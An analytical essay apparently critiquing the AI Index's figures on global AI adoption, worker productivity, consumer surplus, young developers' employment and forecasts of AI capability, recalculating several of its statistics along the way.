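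Across the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, 23% of people who are online use AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. The researchers conclude that the main barrier in these places is access rather than lack of demand. Access probably does matter a great deal, but the 23% depends on the weak assumption that people who go online by phone use AI about as readily as people with a Windows computer. In a country where few people can afford a computer, those who own one are likely to be richer and better educated than the rest.

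This second version can also produce absurd results. In the full table, 55% of Burundi's internet users use AI, one of the highest shares and above Norway's. Burundi had too little data for its own estimate, so the researchers gave it the East African average and then divided that by Burundi's very low rate of internet access. They left such countries out of their 15-country comparison but kept them in the full table.

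### The world estimate and the income gap

The first estimate was that about 15% of the world's working-age population used AI. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with the second-quarter results in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Microsoft calls the richer group of countries the Global North and the poorer group the Global South, although the Global North includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

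| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide between the North and the South as widening, and wrote in *Global AI adoption in 2025* that adoption was growing nearly twice as fast in the North. This is correct in percentage points. In relative terms, however, adoption in both groups has grown by about a quarter since the first half of 2025, and by about 5% in the latest quarter, so the ratio between them has hardly changed.

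The averages imply that more than two-thirds of AI users live in the Global South, although its usage rate of 16.2% is below the world rate of 18.8%. For the regional rates to average to 18.8%, the Global South must have about four-fifths of the world's working-age population.

Worldwide adoption has risen faster in 2026 than in 2025. The share grew by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025, by 1.5 points from then to the first quarter of 2026, and by 1 point in the second quarter. This is some evidence that adoption is accelerating, though the American survey by Bick and colleagues does not show acceleration. But the evidence comes from four estimates, two for half-years and two for quarters, and the latest gain was smaller than the one before.

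China's figures make the trend harder to interpret. Misra and colleagues found that the country's share rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular free chatbot in January 2025, but the Straits Times gives 16.4% for early 2026. Official Chinese figures for adoption have been much higher, according to Forsal.pl. Microsoft has little data from China, and the published list of 19 services does not include Doubao, ByteDance's widely used chatbot. Anyone who switched from DeepSeek to Doubao would no longer be counted, even if they used AI as much as before.

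ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, a Finnish report on the second-quarter figures, reports that Microsoft will count more services in its next edition and expects China's share in particular to rise. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so a ten-point rise there would add almost two points to the world figure, about as much as two quarters of recent growth. Unless Microsoft recalculates the earlier periods, the new edition will show a jump partly because it counts more services, much as the Census Bureau's new question raised the figure for American firms.

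### 53% and 28.3%

The AI Index's eighth takeaway gives 53% for "population adoption", then 64% for the United Arab Emirates, 61% for Singapore and 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th. The three country figures match Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025, but the 53% cannot come from the same series. Microsoft's world figure for that period was 16.3%. Only the Emirates and Singapore were above 53%, with Norway third at 46.4%, and the two leaders have too few people to raise a world average that high.

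Nor can 53% be Microsoft's estimate for the United States, because it would put the country third. It is the 2025 average of the American survey by Bick and colleagues, so the takeaway contains two figures for the same country, and one is almost twice the other. Each answers a different question:

| Question | Figure in the AI Index | Latest figure (second quarter of 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What share of Americans aged 18–64 say they use generative AI? | 53% | 61.8% |
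| What share of Americans aged 15–64 used one of the listed AI services, by Microsoft's estimate? | 28.3% | 33.0% |
| The same for the United Arab Emirates | 64% | 73.3% |
| The same for Singapore | 61% | 64.3% |
| The same for the world | not in the takeaway | 18.8% |

The latest estimate for the United States ranks it 21st in the world for AI use, according to *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, a report by the Austrian news outlet Heute.

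The two American series differ in level but grew at nearly the same rate. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the survey figure rose 24%, from an average of 50% to 61.8%, and Microsoft's estimate rose 25%, from 26.3% to 33.0%. This similarity is reassuring because the two methods share no data and have quite different weaknesses.

The survey is the better guide to the level of use in the United States. Pew's separate survey also found much higher use than Microsoft did, with about half of American adults using chatbots. Americans use many iPhones and Macs, which Microsoft's data covers poorly, and some survey respondents probably count AI features inside other software, which Microsoft leaves out. Microsoft's estimates are more useful for comparing countries because they apply one method to 147 economies. Comparing an American survey result with a Microsoft estimate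 for another country is misleading. It would put the United States well ahead of France, at 53% against 44%, although Microsoft's method puts France far ahead.

Even within Microsoft's ranking, small differences in position mean little. In late 2025, Denmark was 20th with 28.7% and the United States was 24th with 28.3%. That 0.4-point gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty created by the assumptions about phones and missing data.

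### Claude conversations per person

Anthropic measures how much people use its own product instead of how many people use AI. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), Appel, McCrory and colleagues took a sample of one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude and sorted them by country. They then calculated an index for each:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

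The United States had 21.6% of the conversations and an index of 3.62, so its use of Claude per working-age person was about 3.6 times the average for the countries in the calculation. These figures imply that it had about 6% of those countries' working-age population (21.6 ÷ 3.62). Its share of the world's working-age population is nearer 4%, so Anthropic must have divided by a smaller total, presumably because it left out China and other countries where it doesn't offer Claude. An index of 1 is therefore the average for the included countries, not for the world.

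Israel had the highest index, at 7.00, followed by Singapore at 4.57 and Australia at 4.10. India had 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By this measure, Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per person as Indians did. The gap was smaller for the share of people who used any AI service, which Microsoft estimated at 26.3% in the United States and 14.2% in India for the first half of 2025.

Part of this large difference arises because Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, and many of them are programmers. The measures also differ in that Anthropic counts conversations and Microsoft counts users. Ten programmers who have 100 conversations each add as much to Anthropic's measure as 1,000 people who have one each, but they add only ten users to Microsoft's. The gap between rich and poor countries may well be wider in the amount of use than in the number of users, though data from one company can't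 establish this.

The index is also relative. If Claude use doubled everywhere, every country's index would stay the same, so it can't show whether overall use is growing or accelerating.

Both companies find that use rises with income. Appel and colleagues estimate that 1% more economic output per working-age person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person (2^0.7), and a country ten times as rich about five times as much. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and the share of people who use AI, but the rise levels off among rich countries, most of which have user shares between 25% and 45%. They also find that the United States has a lower user share than its income would predict, while Anthropic places it among the leading countries.

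Income accounts for less than half of the variation in Claude use among American states, and Utah's use per person is far above California's. Rich countries also have better internet access and more office workers, so the correlation between income and use across countries doesn't show how much use would rise if only incomes rose.

### What people use it for

Logs are most useful for showing what people do with AI, which few could recall accurately in a survey. Appel and colleagues matched each Claude conversation to a list of occupational tasks. In August 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use. Over the previous eight months, the share for educational tasks had grown from 9.3% to 12.4%, and the share for scientific tasks from 6.3% to 7.2%. The share for business and financial tasks fell from 6% to 3%, but the amount of business use still grew if total use more than doubled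 over the same period.

The share of conversations in which users gave Claude a whole task and left it to finish with little further discussion also rose, from 27% to 39%. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automated in this broad sense, compared with about half on Claude's website. The rise could be due to better models, growing trust among users, or new customers with simpler requests. Appel and colleagues note that better models would suggest more displacement of workers than growing trust would.

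Using a Claude model to sort the conversations adds uncertainty. Anthropic switched to a newer model for this edition, and it classed 49% of conversations as automated, compared with 45% for the older one on the same data, so the switch alone could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. The researchers still found a clear rise in delegated tasks when they used the older model.

In countries with little Claude use, that use is concentrated in programming, which makes up more than half of use in India. Education, science and office work take a larger share in countries with more use. In Microsoft's Copilot records, by contrast, schoolwork is 32.3% more common in the Global South than worldwide, and teaching oneself new skills is 29.2% more common, according to Blu Radio's Colombian news report *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*. People in the Global North use Copilot more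 than average for shopping research and advice.

These percentages are differences from an average, so they don't show how common schoolwork is. For example, an activity that rises from 3% to 4% of use has become 33% more common. The contrast with Claude suggests that each company's records describe its own customers. Someone who wants homework help may choose a different product from someone who writes software.

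### ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users

OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. Misra and colleagues cite 400 million for February 2025. ChatGPT therefore gained about 20 million users a month before February 2025 and about 42 million a month afterward. Proportional growth slowed, however, with the number of users doubling about every seven and a half months before February 2025 and about every twelve months afterward.

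If each user is one person, 1.2 billion users are about 15% of the world's population. But a company can count accounts and devices more easily than people. Someone with a private account and a work account can count twice, as can someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in on both a phone and a laptop. If there were 1.25 counted users for every person, the total would be 960 million people, or about 12% of the population. Other errors make the count too low. A family that shares one account counts as one user, and people who use ChatGPT once a month are missing from most weekly counts.

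Microsoft's estimate offers a rough check on the claim that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. The world has about 5.4 billion people aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% of them is about one billion users of all the listed services together. Roughly 160 million of those are in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. That leaves about 850 million people who could be using ChatGPT, well below the claimed figure.

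Double counting could explain part of the difference, as could users younger than 15 or older than 64. But Microsoft's estimate for the United States is only a little over half the survey figure, so its world estimate is probably also too low. The comparison therefore shows that the number of AI users isn't known to within a couple of hundred million, not that OpenAI's count is inflated.

Adding up different companies' counts would add to the error, because people who use several services would be counted more than once. If 100 people use ChatGPT and 60 of them also use Gemini, the two companies together report 160 users. Microsoft's method avoids this on any single device by counting each person once, however many AI services they visit.

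Double counting distorts the growth rate only if the share of duplicates changes. For example, if more employers each year give their staff separate work accounts, the reported number of users will grow faster than the number of people using AI.

### What each company gains and what outsiders can check

All three companies profit from the impression that AI is spreading fast. Microsoft sells Copilot and cloud computing and owns a large stake in OpenAI. It has also announced a $15 billion investment in the United Arab Emirates, the country at the top of its ranking, including $1.5 billion in the state company G42, according to Skai's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. There is no evidence that the investment influenced the ranking, and the Emirates' lead over third place is too large for a minor adjustment to explain.

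Microsoft publishes its formulas, the list of services and a dataset of country results, so outsiders can compare its estimates with surveys, as with the American figures above. They can't rerun the calculation without the Windows logs and each country's opt-in rate. As an outside check, Misra and colleagues report that people in several developing countries with many AI users also search Google for "ChatGPT" unusually often. This is only modest support, since people can search for a product without using it. Microsoft also cautions that the share of users does not show how much a country gains from AI, according to Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026), a Hungarian business report.

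Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and programmers, so findings about coding and automated work are also advertising for its product. It releases the data behind its index by task and by country, so anyone can combine them with public population figures to recalculate a country's index, or test how the index relates to income. To protect users' privacy, outsiders can't read the conversations, so they have to trust how Claude sorted them.

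OpenAI's user count is the hardest of the three to check. Outside estimates of web traffic or app downloads can show whether growth is plausible, but only OpenAI can tell how many of its 1.2 billion users are people counted again on another device. The company also gains most directly from a large number, which helps it attract investors, business customers and advertisers.

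## Measured effects on workers and consumers

Someone can use AI every day without getting more done, so counts of users don't measure AI's effects. To measure those, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. The most reliable way is to decide at random who gets the tools, because the two groups then differ only by chance, apart from their access to AI. Where that is impossible, researchers compare people who use AI with otherwise similar people who don't, but they can't be sure that the groups have no other relevant differences.

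### Faster and slower workers

In its ninth takeaway, the AI Index reports productivity gains of "14% to 26%" in customer support and software development. Each figure comes from a single study. The lower one is from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents who had the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour than those still waiting for it, and the least experienced gained 30% to 35%. The company did not choose the order at random, so the comparison would overstate the effect if the first teams to get the assistant were about to improve anyway.

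The higher figure comes from Cui and colleagues, who combined randomised trials of almost 5,000 software developers at three companies. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). Random assignment makes it likely that Copilot caused the gain, but the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

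Stanford HAI's economy chapter lists much more varied results, from a tripling of authors' releases to a slowdown among experienced programmers. The slowdown comes from a METR trial, summarised by the blogger Dubach, in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they thought it had made them 20% faster. Stanford HAI records this as a 19% loss of speed, but taking 19% longer per task means completing 16% fewer tasks per hour (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84).

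Developers' experience is a likelier explanation for METR's result than the need for judgment, which the takeaway links to weak or negative effects. METR's developers were programming, as were those in the trials with a 26% gain, but METR's developers already knew their projects well. Junior developers gained most from Copilot.

The measured slowdown is also out of date. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If those who benefit most refuse to take part, the remaining sample makes AI look less useful than it is. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025. The original trial is still important because it showed that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, and many estimates of AI's benefits rely on workers' own reports of time saved.

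*Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured sales instead of speed. Over six months in 2023 and 2024, an online retailer added generative AI to seven customer-facing services in randomised experiments with millions of users and products. The effect on sales ranged from none to a 16.3% increase, depending on the service. Prices and the retailer's other inputs stayed the same, so the higher sales meant that the retailer had become more productive. The economy as a whole gained less than the retailer if some of the extra sales would otherwise have gone to competitors.

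### More code than finished software

Newer studies follow developers for longer and find larger gains, at least in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines 802 developers at a company that publicly set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the goal. The target itself raised output by only about 9%. Most of the gain began when each developer started using AI, and output doubled after about nine months of use.

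Part of the extra output came from extra work. Developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%. The study can't show whether the additional repairs fixed old faults or new ones in code that AI had written. Developers started using AI at different times, so the timing of the increase is fairly good evidence that AI caused much of it. This evidence would be weaker if many of them started just as a busy project began.

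*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the individual changes that developers save, by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The conversational agents added the most, so the added gain in these figures does not grow with each new generation of tools.

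AI's effect on software development is smaller at the stages closer to the user. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in app stores, but downloads did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still have to do, such as deciding what to build and checking the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useless except in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. A standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25, and equal weights chosen here for illustration, is:

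output = (½ × AI effort⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort rises by 180%, from 1 to 2.8, while human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by at most 26%. Further improvements in writing code would then add almost nothing to output until people could review and release software faster, or leave those steps to AI as well.

The share of code that AI writes is an even poorer measure of AI's effect. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of American developers' new Python functions but has raised code output by only 3.6%. Most of the AI-written code evidently replaced code that people would have written.

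### What people would want for giving up AI

The AI Index estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI. Consumer surplus is the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, so it can grow without additional sales if more people use free tools or existing users come to value them more.

For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

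share who would keep AI = 1 ÷ (1 + (offer ÷ median value)^slope)

Half of users would give up AI for about $11.50, the median. The average is the area under the curve up to $500, which comes to $124.50. Multiplying it by the number of users and by twelve months gives the total:

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = $172 billion

The average is almost eleven times the median because a minority reported very high values. If every user valued AI at $11.50 a month, the total would be only $16 billion.

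The total also depends heavily on the highest offer. The published median and average imply a curve with a slope of about 0.41, which falls very slowly as offers rise. The same curve would give a total of about $90 billion with a $200 limit and about $280 billion with a $1,000 limit. The researchers call their $500 limit conservative because 12% of respondents refused even that much. But the implied curve has about 18% refusing $500, so it may overstate refusals at the highest offers, which account for much of the total.

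The estimate rose 48% between July 2025 and March 2026, from $116 billion to $172 billion. Higher value per user accounts for $31 billion of the increase, more users for $19 billion, and the combination of the two for the rest. The AI Index reports $112 billion for 2025 and a 54% rise, apparently because it starts from 95 million users instead of 98.8 million.

The monthly increase in the total has since fallen by more than half. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, with slightly less value per user than in March. Collis, one of the researchers, had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, using the same $98 per user as the 2025 estimate. The value per user has therefore risen in only one of the three intervals between estimates, which is weak evidence of a lasting upward trend.

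No one in the survey had to give up anything or turn down real money, so people may ask for more than they would accept in reality. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and a quarter of them had a paid AI subscription. If respondents use AI more than other users do, the average is too high. People may also forget the AI built into search engines and other products, which would make the average too low.

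The method has some support. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) report in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* that such experiments agree with other ways of measuring the same values. But their study predates ChatGPT, and all three also worked on the new estimate. A stronger test would be to pay some users to go without AI for a month and check that they did. Until someone does this, the survey is good evidence that many people value these tools at more than their price, but $172 billion is only a rough estimate of how much more.

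### The gap for young workers

The AI Index also reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% "from 2024", although its economy chapter dates the fall from a peak in 2022. Both passages rely on an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, who sits on the Index's steering committee, also co-wrote the customer support study and the consumer estimate. Much of the Index's evidence on the effects of AI therefore comes from him and his co-authors.

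The August 2026 version uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

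Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs the two exposed groups started with, 89 remained, which is 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if they had grown as fast as the others. There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment across all ages in the most exposed group still grew by 4%.

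Most of the missing jobs result from firms hiring fewer young workers for exposed occupations. Those already employed did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Because workers leave this age group when they turn 26, its numbers fall quickly when hiring slows.

The AI Index cites a gap of 16%, a figure that adjusts for changes at each firm. The newer figure of 19% is a simple comparison, so the two shouldn't be used to measure a change. By the simple comparison, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

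### Is AI the cause?

A payroll comparison can show that employment in the two groups of occupations diverged, but not why. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates, allow more remote work and pay better, so anything else that affected such jobs could produce the same pattern. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The researchers tested several explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. For firms with records since 2018, the table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

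| The comparison allows for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| nothing else | 17.9 |
| sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| remote work | 15.2 |
| share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| all three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, at least by this measure. Education explains about half, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap is too uncertain to rule out zero. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, the smaller, adjusted gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

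Lambert and Schindler find that the link between AI exposure and weak hiring of beginners shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. Remote work is a plausible explanation because beginners may be harder to train when colleagues rarely meet them, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI.

But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline in young people's share of new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work therefore can't be the whole explanation in these firms. Lambert and Schindler, though, used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and measured seniority by role instead of age, so either result could depend on its data. Remote work and AI may also act together, since firms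 that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

The timing only partly supports AI as the cause. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other studies in the United States and Britain also find weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but the weakness began in 2022, and ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of that year. In the payroll data, exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then lost that advantage, so part of the decline was a return to normal. But they were back at their earlier position by November 2022, and the gap has kept growing for more than three years since, which a temporary shock doesn't explain well.

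The best evidence that AI helped cause the fall in young workers' employment comes from differences in how people use it. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference.

The gap may be much smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows that exposed jobs for young people grew faster than other jobs. Some young people may have found similar work in those sectors instead, although changes in how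 the Census Bureau weights the survey also account for part of the difference.

Unemployment figures show little sign of a crisis. Wu finds no spike in unemployment among graduates, and Stanford HAI cites data in which unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points for the most exposed workers between 2022 and early 2025, compared with 0.9 for the least exposed. This is good evidence against mass displacement but weaker evidence against a hiring problem, because graduates who can't find an office job may take another kind of job or go back to university, and then don't count as unemployed. Statistics by occupation also usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so they leave out people looking for their first.

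### Why national statistics show so little

If AI assists only a small share of a country's work, even a large gain on those tasks raises total output only slightly. Bick and colleagues estimated that share at 1% to 5% of American working hours in late 2024. If AI raises output by 25% in 5% of all hours, total output rises by 1.25%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

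American productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the average of the previous decade. Brynjolfsson suggests this may be the start of a "J-curve", in which firms first bear the cost of reorganising around a new technology and see the benefits only later. One good year can't confirm this, since productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economic research group, puts AI's current contribution to a related measure, total factor productivity, at only 0.01 points.

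Evidence from firms is mixed as well. In a study of 12,000 European firms, adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% without reducing employment in the short run. But in a survey of 6,000 executives in four countries, most firms reported hardly any gain so far. Findings from McKinsey and AI100 are closer to the executives' view. The share of McKinsey's respondents who credit AI with any earnings has stayed flat, and AI100 concluded that AI is "not yet paying its way".

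Output statistics miss some of the gains from AI. An employee who uses AI to finish a report an hour early and then takes a longer lunch has benefited, but the firm's output is the same. Gross domestic product counts what people pay for, so it leaves out most of the value of free chatbots. If a student cancels a $50 lesson because a free chatbot explains the homework just as well, the student is better off and measured output falls by $50.

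## Forecasts and how they turned out

Trends in test scores, task lengths and adoption describe the past. Forecasters also have to judge whether a trend will continue at the same pace and what a system further along it could do in practice, so forecasters who accept the same measurements disagree by decades about when AI will match human professionals.

### Extending the line to a month of work

The simplest forecast extends METR's 50% time horizon, which was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A popular target is a task that takes a person a working month, which METR's Megan Kinniment defined as 167 hours, as 張 (2025) reports in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, a Taiwanese news story. The number of doublings between the two is:

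log₂(167 ÷ 12) = 3.8

Each of METR's three doubling times for its revised task suite gives a different date:

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Time needed for 3.8 doublings | Working month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

In July 2025, METR's trend of one doubling every seven months put the same target in early 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6, the same pace reaches it in spring 2028. The forecast has therefore moved earlier mostly because of progress already made, and only partly because of a faster assumed pace in future.

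All three dates assume that the doubling time stays constant and that the starting value is right. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the lower end would delay the working month to November 2027, and starting from the upper end would put it in July 2026. METR has too few long tasks to check whether any model reached a working month that early. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview doesn't show which doubling time is right either, because the three trends predict between 15 and 19 hours for April 2026 and METR could establish only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

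A model that reached the target would still fail half of all month-long tasks. Requiring 80% success delays the date by about a year. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was between three and four hours, and if that doubles every 4.2 months, it will reach a working month in spring 2028. The tasks are also well-specified software problems, so the date doesn't apply to a month of work in general.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* raised a similar objection in 2025, when many readers took METR's study to mean that AI would replace most workers within five years. The post cited language models that had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. It also argued that METR's data were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but that argument looks weaker now that the trend has sped up.

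Some forecasts from that time are too vague to check. Marcus quotes a social media prediction that within 12 months AI would do "a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. More than a year later, people could still argue about whether it came true, because nobody had defined "a reasonable job" or listed the tasks.

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines its terms more carefully. Its April and May 2026 survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute regularly surveys the same panel, which includes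 AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments).

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

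The 2050 estimate doesn't account for the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Multiplying the estimated probabilities by 0.8 to include that chance gives overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s. The calculation is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

The panel's date also includes the time needed to convince a majority of panelists, which could be years if the evidence is mixed. A footnote adds uncertainty by defining AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

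Asking forecasters about each other's opinions has caused confusion before. An earlier survey asked what share of panelists would choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for 2030. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, it doesn't follow that this scenario has a 30% chance of happening. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after criticism of this framing.

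A median also leaves out a great deal of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the forecasts predicted far less progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence imply.

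The forecasts in the AI Index's chapter on public opinion are mainly about AI's effects. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of AI experts but only 44% of American adults expect AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years. For schools, the shares are 61% and 24%. Nearly two-thirds of the public expect AI to eliminate jobs, while a third of the experts expect little change and 19% expect more jobs. The experts also give higher projections than the public for how many Americans will use AI companions daily between 2027 and 2040. These forecasts are about AI's benefits and use, so they are not evidence for the Index's claim that capability is accelerating.

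### Where forecasters guessed too low

Short-range forecasts are more useful for judging forecasters because some of the results are already known. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on the institute's panel, compares many forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
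| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

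LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel predicted that the top score would not reach 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. The hard subset had 15 problems, so the median forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note below the institute's post, earlier models had together solved three different problems, but none had solved more than one. Luck matters with so few problems, since a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about one time in six. Todd gives a higher record of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 problems and much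 harder to attribute to luck.

The experts were too cautious, apparently because they in effect assumed that the faster pace since 2024 would not last. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months per doubling, the same as METR's original long-run trend. METR published Mythos Preview's result three days before the survey closed.

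The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from Mythos Preview's three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at 4.2 months per doubling. If it took until the end of 2030, the doubling time would exceed three years. Such a slowdown is possible, but it would depart sharply from any trend METR has measured.

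The FrontierMath comparison exaggerates the error, because Todd was forecasting scores on the uncorrected test, where 94% was probably impossible to reach. His forecast was still too low, since he says the record had already reached 40% at the end of 2025, a year before his target date.

Forecasts about mathematical research were less accurate. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years.

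If the proof holds, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. A person with a median of 2054 may still have given 2026 a small chance. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Even so, a result that many forecasters considered this unlikely should reduce confidence in their other dates for difficult intellectual work.

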